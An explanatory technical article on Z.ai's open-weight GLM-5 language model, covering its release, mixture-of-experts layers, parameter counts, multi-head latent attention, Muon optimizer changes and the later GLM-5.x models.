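# GLM-5: architecture, training and hardware compatibility of Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter model

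## What GLM-5 is and the basic ideas behind it

GLM-5 is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 11 February 2026. It reads and writes text, and Z.ai built it mainly for programming and for long tasks in which it works as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, are open, so anyone can download them and, with enough hardware, run the model. It needs a lot of hardware because it has 744 billion parameters, although it uses only about 40 billion of them to process each token (usually a word or part of a word).

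Z.ai, which operates in China as Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded it in 2019. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, citing national security, and American firms have since needed a license to export controlled technology to it. Z.ai went public on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026, the first of China's major language-model companies to do so. The export restrictions are much of the reason people care which chips GLM-5 was trained on and which it runs on.

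Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*, date GLM-5 to 12 February, but the programmer Simon Willison described the download on 11 February in his blog post *GLM-5* (2026). The dates probably differ because of the time difference with Beijing. Zhipu announced the release on the social network Weibo on the 12th, according to *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026) ("Wisepilot" looks like a machine translation of Zhipu). The company put the weights on the model-hosting sites Hugging Face and ModelScope under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the license notice. Developers without the hardware to run it could pay for Z.ai's API, which lets their programs send text to the model on Z.ai's servers and receive its answers. Subscribers on Z.ai's Max plan got GLM-5 at once, and the company promised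 it to Pro subscribers within five days.

The technical report, *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues, 2026), followed on 17 February, according to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of what outsiders know about the inside of the model comes from this report. Although the model's weights are open, the report only describes the training data and does not supply it.

Some developers had already used GLM-5 without knowing who made it. On 6 February OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, listed a free model called "Pony Alpha" without naming its maker, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Zhipu then confirmed on Weibo that Pony was GLM-5. Going by OpenRouter's launch date, the model's identity was secret for five or six days, although *The Secret is Out*, from the coding tool Kilo, which offered GLM-5 free for a time, says "the past few weeks".

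In February 2026, GLM-5 was the best open-weight model on several public measures. Zeng and colleagues report that it was the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Intelligence Index v4.0, which combines ten tests and is published by the firm Artificial Analysis. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, lists scores of 77.8% for GLM-5, 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The latter two were the leading closed models at the time, and both companies have long since replaced them.

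### Tokens, parameters and layers

Given some text, a language model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. Common English words are usually one token each, while longer or rarer words often split into several. The unfinished sentence "The river burst its" can therefore be treated as four tokens, one for each word.

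The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the four vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adjusts every vector a little. After the last layer, the model converts the vector for the last token, "its", into probabilities for the next token, such as 0.8 for "banks", 0.05 for "way", and very small numbers for nearly everything else. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

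Parameters are the numbers used to adjust the vectors. If each vector had three entries, a matrix that turned one vector into another would hold 3 × 3 = 9 parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion such parameters, in much larger matrices spread across about 80 layers.

GLM-5 is a transformer, a type of neural network whose layers each have two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. The second part processes each token separately, and in a mixture-of-experts model it contains the experts.

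### Attention and the KV cache

To predict "banks", the vector for "its" must include the information that the text is about a river. Attention adds this information using three more vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. The layer computes them by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. The query represents what is relevant to the token. The layer compares it with other tokens' keys, and if a key scores high, that key's token passes on the information in its value.

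For "its", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token so far, itself included: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. It divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, which keeps the scores from growing with the size of the vectors, and gets a score for each token:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

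The second formula, the softmax, turns scores into weights that add up to one. If the scores for "The", "river", "burst" and "its" are 0, 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds the four results together, and mixes the sum into the vector for "its", which now includes much of the information from "river". A real layer does this many times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own matrices, so that one head can track grammar while another tracks the topic.

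Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the key and value for "river" stay the same whatever follows it. The software can therefore store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache and reuse them. With the cache, generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache with four entries per layer, and produces the probabilities from which the software picks "banks". In decoding, the model processes one new token at a time. It computes a query, key and value for "banks", compares the query with the five keys now in the cache, and predicts the full stop.

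The cache saves the model from processing the whole text again for every token it writes, but it takes up memory that grows with each token of text, and long prompts still take a lot of computation to read. Prefill on our four tokens takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons of a query with a key in each head of each layer. For a prompt of 202,752 tokens, the longest that GLM-5 handles, the total is about 20.6 billion. Much of GLM-5's design aims to reduce this memory and computation. The model stores a compressed form of the keys and values, and it uses a lightweight scorer to pick which earlier tokens get a full comparison.

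### Experts and the router

In an ordinary transformer, the second part of a layer is one network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small set of learned parameters that scores the experts for each token.

In a layer with four experts, the router might choose the second and fourth for "its", with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The layer then runs only those two and adds their outputs in that proportion. If each expert holds a million parameters, the layer stores four million and uses two million. The router may choose a different pair for "river", so all four experts have to stay available. The word "expert" is slightly misleading, since nobody assigns the networks subjects to specialize in. The division of labor develops during training and need not match any category a person would recognize.

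GLM-5 has 256 experts to choose from in a layer, and only 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters (5.4%) are active for each token. It therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, but all 744 billion parameters still have to be stored.

### The stages of training

Training starts from random parameters and text that people have written. In pre-training, the model is given "The river burst its" and has to predict the next token, which in the training text is "banks". If the model gives "banks" a probability of 0.2, the loss, a measure of error, is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61; at 0.8 it is 0.22. After each batch of text, an optimizer adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict the next token.

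Mid-training uses the same objective on different material. Zeng and colleagues used it to extend GLM-5's context from about 4,000 to about 200,000 tokens, training on long documents and records of agents at work. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. If asked which word in our sentence is the verb, it might well respond with another grammar question.

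Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses that problem by training the model on example conversations and task records, so that it responds to a question with an answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next and needs only a way to grade answers, not examples of correct ones. Suppose the model tries the verb question four times. Three of these attempts, or rollouts, give "burst" and earn a reward of 1, and the fourth gives "banks" and earns 0. The average reward is 0.75, and a common method is to make attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Code can be graded with automatic tests. Z.ai ran RL on reasoning first, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. To keep later stages from erasing what earlier ones had taught, it added a distillation step, in which the model learns from its own earlier versions.

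### Number formats

The memory a parameter takes depends on how many bits store it. BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, stores a sign, a power of two and a short fraction, as in scientific notation. FP8 does the same in 8 bits with a less precise fraction. INT8 and INT4 store each weight as a whole number, which is multiplied by a scale shared across a group of weights. Converting weights to a smaller format is called quantization, and it reduces precision. The table shows how the four formats store a weight of 0.37, assuming the largest weight in its group is 0.7. The last column excludes the small extra space for the scales.

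| Format | Bits per parameter | 0.37 becomes | 744 billion parameters take |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 0.3691 | 1,488 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 0.375 | 744 GB |
| INT8 | 8 | 0.3693 | 744 GB |
| INT4 | 4 | 0.4 | 372 GB |

INT8 does better than FP8 on this weight, but not always. INT8's steps are all the same size, while FP8's get smaller toward zero, so FP8 often handles groups that mix large and tiny numbers better. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, links to GLM-5 in BF16 and in FP8. Willison saw the BF16 version on Hugging Face at 1.51 terabytes, close to the 1,488 gigabytes in the table. Engineers can also use different precisions for the stored weights and the activations, which are the vectors that pass through the network as it runs. For example, W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations.

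### GLM-5 in figures

| Property | GLM-5 |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 744 billion |
| Active parameters per token | about 40 billion |
| Training text for the base model | 28.5 trillion tokens |
| Context | 202,752 tokens |
| Maximum output | 128K (131,072) tokens |
| Input and output | text only |
| License | MIT |

The context is the most text that the model can take into account at once, including both prompt and answer. Its maximum length is 202,752 tokens (198 × 1,024), or roughly 150,000 English words, which Z.ai usually rounds to 200K. Zeng and colleagues trained the model's sparse attention on sequences of 202,752 tokens, and Z.ai used the same limit for one of the tests on the *GLM-5* model card. SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's documentation, gives the API limits as 200K of context and 128K of output.

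### The models that followed

GLM-5 is no longer Z.ai's newest model. *New Released* dates GLM-5.1, which Z.ai designed to work alone for up to eight hours, to 7 April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which has a million-token context, to 16 June. The repository lists both with the same 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters as GLM-5. The release notes date GLM-5.3 to 18 August, but 吕 (2026) had already covered its launch on 14 August in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3* states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the 753 billion parameters in the Yicai report probably reflect a different way of counting. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion total and 18 billion active parameters, followed on 26 August and also accepts images. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token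 context* (2026) reports that GLM-5.4 reached subscribers to Z.ai's Coding Plan on 23 November, with image input and a million-token context. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, explains that it has 750 billion parameters and runs a block of its layers twice for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Its weights were not open at launch, but Z.ai plans to publish them after "necessary safety hardening", according to its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.4*. GLM-5.5 is to bring a larger increase in size, to about 3 trillion parameters, and Z.ai's management expected to launch it in December, according to 吕 (2026) in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, also for Yicai. Z.ai had first meant to release it in November, and new US limits on the use of American chips in foreign data centers could delay it until the first quarter of 2027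 or later, according to insider accounts reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

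## The expert layers and where the 744 billion parameters sit

Nearly 98% of GLM-5's parameters belong to experts. The first three of the model's 78 layers are dense, meaning that every token goes through the same ordinary network in each layer. The other 75 are mixture-of-experts layers, each with 256 experts to choose from and one more that always runs.

### One layer, step by step

After the attention part of an MoE layer, a token reaches the router as a vector $x$ of 6,144 numbers. The router holds a vector $r_i$ of the same length for each of the 256 experts. It takes the dot product of $x$ with each $r_i$ and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

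$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x \cdot r_i}}$$

Unlike the softmax in attention, the sigmoid scores every expert separately, so several experts can score close to 1 for the same token.

The router then picks eight experts, mostly those with the highest scores. It divides their scores by the sum of the eight, so that they add up to one, and multiplies them by 2.5. The layer runs the eight experts $E_i$ and also the shared expert, which needs no score because it processes every token. Leaving out a normalization step, the result is:

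$$y = x + E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = 2.5\,\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{chosen}} s_j}$$

The sigmoid and the factor of 2.5 both appear in config.json, the settings file that comes with the weights. Hugging Face has a copy of the file. The usual argument for a shared expert is that it can learn what nearly all tokens need, so the other 256 experts don't each have to learn it.

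Each expert is a small network of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 6,144 numbers into 2,048. The expert passes one result through SiLU, a smooth function that keeps large positive numbers and shrinks negative ones toward zero, and multiplies the output entry by entry with the other result. The third matrix turns the 2,048 products back into 6,144 numbers. The networks in the three dense layers work the same way but have a width of 12,288, six times that of one expert. A token in an MoE layer goes through nine experts with a combined width of 18,432, so it gets more computation there than in a dense layer.

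### Keeping the experts equally busy

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that does well early in training gets more tokens, learns more and then scores even higher, while others hardly train at all. Overused experts also slow everything down, because the chips that hold them become a bottleneck. The router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, so an even split would send each expert one token in 32.

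An older remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but the model then trades some predictive accuracy for balance. *GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai's technical report on the earlier model, instead describes loss-free balance routing. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score only when choosing experts. After each training step, the bias rises by 0.001 if the expert got less than its share and falls by 0.001 if it got more. Zeng and colleagues kept GLM-4.5's settings for GLM-5 except for a few that they list, which do not include routing.

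In the four-expert layer from the previous section, the router chose the second and fourth experts for "its". Suppose the four scores are 0.30, 0.84, 0.33 and 0.36. Without biases, the second and fourth experts are chosen, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (before the factor of 2.5). Now suppose the third expert has received too few tokens for 50 steps, which has raised its bias to 0.05, while the other biases are still zero. Its score for selection becomes 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, so it replaces the fourth expert. Its weight is still calculated from the original score, 0.33 / (0.84 + 0.33) ≈ 0.28, so the bias affects which experts run without inflating their weights.

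Z.ai updated GLM-4.5's biases for the first 15 trillion tokens of training and then froze them. If it used the same cutoff for GLM-5, the biases stayed fixed for the last 13.5 trillion of that model's 28.5 trillion tokens. The biases even out the load over whole batches, but most of a single document's tokens could still go to a few experts. *GLM-4.5* describes discouraging this with the older kind of penalty, applied within each sequence at a weight of only 0.0001.

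### Fewer layers, more experts

The table shows how Z.ai changed the architecture between the two models, using the figures from Zeng and colleagues.

| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355 billion | 744 billion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion |
| Dense layers | 3 | 3 |
| MoE layers | 89 | 75 |
| Multi-token prediction (MTP) layers | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden size (length of a token's vector) | 5,120 | 6,144 |
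| Width of a dense network | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Width of an expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 160 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 96 | 64 |
| Vocabulary (distinct tokens) | 151,552 | 154,880 |

All the GLM-5 figures for layers, widths, experts, heads and vocabulary agree with config.json. The only difference I would flag is absent from the table: 

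Zeng and colleagues give the length of a query or key in each attention head as 192, while config.json gives 256 because it also counts the 64 entries that carry the token's position. GLM-4.6 kept GLM-4.5's dimensions, according to a copy of its settings file on Hugging Face.

In *GLM-4.5*, Z.ai explained that it had made that model narrower and deeper than DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have 61 layers each, because deeper models reasoned better in its experiments. GLM-5 partly reverses this. Its expert layers have the same layout as DeepSeek-V3's, with one shared expert and 256 others of width 2,048, eight of which are chosen for each token, but it still has 17 more layers than DeepSeek-V3.

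Zeng and colleagues say they did this to reduce the communication that expert parallelism requires. A layer's experts are too large for one chip, so engineers spread them over many. With eight chips, each could hold 32 of the 256. When a token's chosen experts are on other chips, its vector has to travel there and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. Each added layer therefore requires another round trip, while adding experts to a layer doesn't increase the traffic because each token still goes to only eight of them.

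At 16 bits per number, a GLM-5 vector takes 12,288 bytes. If all eight experts are on different chips from the token, eight copies go out and eight results come back, which is roughly 197 kilobytes per layer and 14.7 megabytes over 75 layers. The same calculation gives 14.6 megabytes for GLM-4.5, which has shorter vectors and 89 MoE layers. With 89 MoE layers, GLM-5 would need 17.5 megabytes. Cutting the layers therefore roughly offset the extra data from the longer vectors, and it also reduced the number of round trips by 16%. The reduction in round trips probably matters more when the model writes one token at a time, because the messages are then small and most of the delay is spent waiting rather than transferring data.

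It is unclear whether GLM-5's reduced depth hurt its reasoning. Its base model scores lower than GLM-4.5's on two mathematics tests (68.8 against 79.4 on GSM8K and 56.4 against 61.0 on MATH) but higher on BBH, a general reasoning test. The training data also changed, so the lower scores may not be due to depth.

### Adding up the parameters

Each expert has three matrices of 6,144 × 2,048 entries, or about 37.7 million parameters. There are 257 experts in each of 75 layers, for a total of 19,275 experts and 727.6 billion parameters. GLM-4.5 has 14,329 experts of 23.6 million parameters each. Z.ai doubled the size of the model by making each expert 60% larger and using 35% more experts.

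The rest of the model is small by comparison. Attention in a layer uses about 165 million parameters, and the indexer, which picks earlier tokens for sparse attention, uses another 9.4 million. The embedding table and the output layer have 0.95 billion parameters each. The embedding table turns each of the 154,880 tokens in the vocabulary into its first vector, and the output layer turns the last vector into probabilities.

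| Part | Calculation | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75 × 257 × 37.7 million | 727.6 billion | 25.5 billion |
| Attention and indexers | 78 × 174.4 million | 13.6 billion | 13.6 billion |
| Dense networks | 3 × 226.5 million | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Routers | 75 × 1.6 million | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Embedding table and output layer | 2 × 154,880 × 6,144 | 1.9 billion | 0.95 billion |
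| Total | | 743.9 billion | 40.8 billion |

The last column counts only nine experts per layer and leaves out the embedding table, because the model looks up just one row of it per token. Without the output layer, the active total is 39.9 billion. The total with or without it is consistent with Z.ai's "40 billion". Attention makes up less than 2% of the stored parameters but a third of the active ones, so making the experts even sparser would save less computation than it might seem.

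The figure of 40 billion active parameters is also for a single token, and a server usually processes many users' tokens together. If the router spread its choices evenly and at random, 32 tokens would use about 64% of the experts in a layer, and 100 tokens would use about 96%.

### Why the published figures differ

The files on Hugging Face contain 753,864,139,008 parameters, according to SemiAnalysis, about 10 billion more than the total above. The difference is the MTP layer, which predicts tokens further ahead and has its own attention and 257 experts. The dimensions in config.json give 743,911,218,432 parameters for the main model and 9,952,920,576 for the MTP layer, including the small normalization parameters that the table omits, and these add up to exactly the published count.

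This also settles a discrepancy over the number of layers. Zeng and colleagues write that they reduced the count to 80, but the layers in their table add up to 79 even with the MTP layer. Both config.json and NVIDIA's *GLM-5, GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.2*, a documentation page for its training software, give 78 without the MTP layer. Two more MoE layers would add almost 20 billion parameters to the files, so 80 is probably a round number.

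The counting rule printed with that table includes the MTP layer and excludes the embedding table and output layer. It correctly gives 355.2 billion for GLM-4.5, but it gives 752.0 billion for GLM-5. The published 744 billion fits the opposite rule, which includes the embedding table and output layer and excludes the MTP layer. The printed rule also appears in *GLM-4.5*, so Z.ai may have copied the caption from there and taken the new total from somewhere else.

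The 753 billion in press reports on GLM-5.3 has a similar explanation. SemiAnalysis lists 753,329,940,480 parameters in the files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. That is 534,198,528 fewer than GLM-5 has, which is exactly the size of 57 indexers. NVIDIA notes that GLM-5.2 reuses the indexers' selections. The 750 billion figure for GLM-5.4 looks like the same total, rounded, but there are no public files to check it against.

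### Running layers twice in GLM-5.4

According to Maier, who worked from Z.ai's blog post, a token in GLM-5.4 goes through layers 1 to 26 once, then layers 27 to 54 twice, then the last 24 once. Each token therefore makes 106 layer passes, although the model stores only 78 layers. Z.ai calls this design a Loop Transformer. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Willison noted that three days before GLM-5.4, Thinking Machines Lab announced Inkling 2 Mini, a model that runs its middle layers three times.

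Looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. Z.ai instead converted the finished GLM-5 base model into a looped one through further training. At first, the values in the vectors grew from one pass to the next, and the later layers received inputs unlike any in their earlier training. Z.ai added a gate that sets how much of each pass's new result to write back for each token. In the trained model, the first pass makes small changes, with larger ones for harder tokens, and the second writes its full update.

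The loop could also have required a second KV cache for the 28 repeated layers. Z.ai avoided most of that extra memory by having the second pass reuse both the first pass's sparse-attention selection of earlier tokens and the cached entries for those tokens. The second pass keeps its own cache only for the latest 128 tokens.

The extra computation is harder to avoid. If GLM-5.4 has GLM-5's dimensions and runs eight routed experts on both passes, the 28 additional layer runs use about 14 billion parameters a second time, so each token takes as much computation as in a model with about 54 billion active parameters. Each token would also go through 103 rounds of expert routing, more than GLM-4.5's 89, which would undo Z.ai's earlier reduction in communication.

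Z.ai has published one controlled test of the loop, on a 30-billion-parameter model. The looped version scored higher than an ordinary version of the same size on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 3.3 points on IFBench (instruction following) to 11.3 points on AIME25 (mathematics). Its answers were also 2 to 15% shorter. However, it used about 10% more training compute, which may explain some of the gain. Maier also points out that low starting scores (19% on AIME25) make it hard to predict the effect at 750 billion parameters.

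Z.ai claims that the full model is as intelligent as a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, according to 罗's Beijing News report *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026). The launch announcement included no benchmark scores to support this. In a comparison in Z.ai's documentation, GLM-5.4 beat GLM-5.3 in 51.1% of cases and lost in 23.1%, but the documentation doesn't specify the tasks or the method of judging. Z.ai opened the API on 2 December at the previous model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Developers can now run their own benchmarks through the API, but they will need the weights to measure how much the second pass contributes.

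## How GLM-5 compresses attention memory

GLM-5's KV cache grows with the length of a conversation, while its experts take up a fixed amount of memory. With GLM-4.5's attention design and layer count, the cache for a conversation of 202,752 tokens would take 76 GB at 16 bits per number, nearly filling an 80 GB accelerator. GLM-5's cache for the same conversation takes 18 GB. Most of the saving comes from multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Z.ai's first attempts with MLA scored worse than its old attention method, so it changed the optimizer and the shape of the attention heads.

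### How GLM-4.5 shares keys and values

GLM-4.5 has 96 attention heads in each layer. If every head had its own key and value of 128 numbers each, a layer would store 96 × 256 = 24,576 numbers per token. Grouped-query attention (GQA) reduces this by having several heads share a key and value. GLM-4.5 puts 12 heads in each group, so a layer stores only eight pairs, or 8 × 256 = 2,048 numbers per token. Each head still has its own query, but all the heads in a group compare their queries with the same keys.

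### From 6,144 numbers to 576

MLA gives every head its own keys and values but computes them all from one short vector, the latent. A GLM-5 layer starts with a token's vector $x$ of 6,144 numbers. One matrix, the down-projection, turns it into a latent $c$ of 512 numbers. Another produces a key $k^R$ of 64 numbers, which carries the token's position. The layer stores these 576 numbers in the KV cache. Each head $h$ has two up-projection matrices, which turn the latent into that head's key and value. Leaving out normalization:

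$$c = W^{D}x, \qquad k^{R} = \text{RoPE}(W^{R}x), \qquad k_h = W^{UK}_h c, \qquad v_h = W^{UV}_h c$$

Each head's key has 192 numbers computed from the latent, plus the 64 positional numbers that all heads share. Its value has 256 numbers, also computed from the latent. Across 64 heads, the model therefore expands the latent's 512 numbers into 64 × (192 + 256) = 28,672. The expansion can't add information, but the model learns both projections together during training, so the latent can hold what the heads use.

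GLM-5 also compresses queries, from 6,144 numbers to 2,048, before expanding them for the 64 heads. This saves parameters, since the two query matrices in each layer together have about 46 million, while a single full-size matrix would have 101 million. It doesn't affect the cache, because the model doesn't reuse old queries.

### Decoding without rebuilding the keys

If the layer expanded the latents during decoding, it would rebuild the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new token, using 14.7 million multiplications per earlier token. The layer can avoid this by multiplying in a different order.

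Take a tiny head whose latents have two numbers and whose keys have three. Suppose that the latent for "river" is (2, 1), and the key matrix turns it into a key:

$$W^{UK}_h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{UK}_h \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the query for "its" is (1, 2, 0), its dot product with this key is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The layer can instead multiply the query by the transposed matrix, which gives (3, 2), and take the dot product with the latent: 6 + 2 = 8. In general:

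$$q^{\top}\left(W^{UK}_h c\right) = \left(W^{UK\,\top}_h q\right)^{\top} c$$

The layer converts the query once and then compares it with every latent in the cache. For values, the layer adds up the latents, weighted by attention, and multiplies only the sum by the head's value matrix. Engineers call this matrix absorption. The total for converting queries and sums is again 14.7 million multiplications, but the layer now does them once per new token, however many tokens are in the cache.

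Absorption is also why MLA has a separate positional key. GLM-5 marks positions with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in a query or key by angles that depend on the token's position. If the model rotated the keys computed from the latent, the rotation between the query and the key matrix would differ for each earlier token, so a single converted query would no longer work for all of them. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) explains that each head in MLA instead adds two dot products, one with the latent and one with the positional key.

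The absorbed form requires more arithmetic. For each cached token, a head does 576 multiplications for the score and 512 for the weighted sum, or 1,088 in all. With expanded keys and values, it would do 256 for each, or 512 in all. During training and prefill, many queries use the same keys, so expanding each latent once is worthwhile. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat MLA as ordinary multi-head attention in those phases and count the longer dot products only in decoding.

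### How much memory this saves

The table compares the caches at 16 bits per number. It leaves out the multi-token prediction layer and the extra keys that GLM-5 stores for sparse attention.

| | GLM-4.5 (GQA) | GLM-5 (MLA) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token and layer | 2,048 | 576 |
| Bytes per token and layer | 4,096 | 1,152 |
| Layers | 92 | 78 |
| Cache per token | 377 KB | 90 KB |
| Cache for 131,072 tokens (128K) | 49.4 GB | 11.8 GB |
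| Cache for 202,752 tokens (about 200K) | 76.4 GB | 18.2 GB |

Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on at most 131,072 tokens at a time, so the last figure for that model is hypothetical. GLM-5's cache is 4.2 times smaller than GLM-4.5's. MLA reduces it by a factor of 3.6, and having fewer layers reduces it by a further factor of 1.2.

DeepSeek-V3 stores the same 576 numbers per layer but has only 61 layers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama-3.1 405B, which both use GQA.

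The advantage can disappear under tensor parallelism, in which several chips split the heads of a layer between them. With eight chips, each can store one of GLM-4.5's eight key-value pairs, which takes 47 KB per token. GLM-5's latent serves all 64 heads, so every chip needs a full copy, which takes 90 KB per token. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, measured the effect on a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that they had converted to run with either kind of cache. On eight Nvidia H20-3e chips, the model produced 22 to 35% more tokens per second with grouped keys and values than with latents, at the same batch sizes. Operators of GLM-5 can avoid the duplication by giving each chip different conversations instead of different heads.

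### Why the first version scored lower

Z.ai trained both GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with an optimizer called Muon. Many optimizers, such as the widely used AdamW, adjust the step size for each parameter separately. Muon works on whole matrices. It keeps a running average $M$ of the gradients, which show how the loss responds to each parameter. Any such matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, the strengths of the matrix in different directions. Muon sets all the nonzero ones to 1:

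$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

This step, orthogonalization, keeps a few strong directions from dominating the update. An exact calculation would be slow, so Z.ai approximates it with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. According to *GLM-4.5*, Z.ai then scales the update to a typical size of 0.2 per entry before applying the learning rate.

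In Z.ai's experiments with Muon, MLA did worse than GQA with eight key-value pairs (GQA-8), which GLM-4.5 uses. Z.ai then tried two changes, Muon Split and MLA-256. The four tests cover reading comprehension (RACE), general reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

| | RACE | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-8 | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
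| MLA + Muon Split | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| MLA-256 + Muon Split | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

These must be smaller models or shorter training runs than GLM-5 itself, whose finished base model scores 87.4 on BBH.

### Muon Split

The original recipe stacks the up-projections of all heads into one matrix each for queries, keys and values, and orthogonalizes each stack as a whole. Muon Split orthogonalizes every head's part separately. Suppose that two heads have one row each, and the running average of their gradients is:

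$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both heads' gradients mostly involve the first input, but the first head's are much larger. Orthogonalizing the whole matrix gives approximately:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & -0.10 \\ 0.10 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows now have to be at right angles, so the second head's update mostly changes its weights for the second input, although its own gradient pointed mainly to the first. With Muon Split, the rows become (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.32), and each head's update follows its own gradient. Zeng and colleagues explain that splitting helps because it lets the weights of different heads update at different scales.

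The shapes of the matrices may explain why MLA needs this more than GQA does. In GLM-5, the stacked key up-projection has 12,288 rows (64 heads × 192) but only 512 columns. A matrix can't have more independent directions than it has rows or columns, so an update to the whole stack has at most 512 directions for 64 heads to share. If Muon treats the heads separately, each can have 192. GLM-4.5's key matrix has 1,024 rows and 5,120 columns, so each of its eight key heads can have all 128 of its directions even without splitting. Z.ai has not published a test of this explanation.

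Muon Split also seems to have made training more stable. Attention scores can grow so large during training that the softmax puts almost all the weight on one token. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another large model trained with Muon, describes a remedy called clipping, in which the optimizer shrinks a head's query and key matrices when that head's largest score exceeds a threshold. GLM-4.5 instead normalized its queries and keys, which is awkward with MLA because normalizing the expanded keys would interfere with absorption. Zeng and colleagues report that GLM-5's scores stayed stable in pre-training with Muon Split and no clipping.

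### Does it match GQA?

Muon Split recovers a little over half of MLA's average deficit to GQA-8 across the four tests, and MLA-256 with Muon Split recovers about two-thirds. This final version equals GQA-8 on RACE and is within 0.1 points on GSM8K, but is 2.0 points behind on BBH and 1.9 behind on HumanEval. These scores support a weaker claim than the one Zeng and colleagues make, that Muon Split brings MLA up to the performance of GQA-8.

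HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its gap is about three problems and could easily be chance. BBH has about 6,500 questions, so a two-point gap is harder to dismiss, although scores can also vary randomly between training runs. The GSM8K scores show how noisy such comparisons are. Muon Split lowered the result from 46.2 to 45.0, and then a change to the head size raised it to 47.5.

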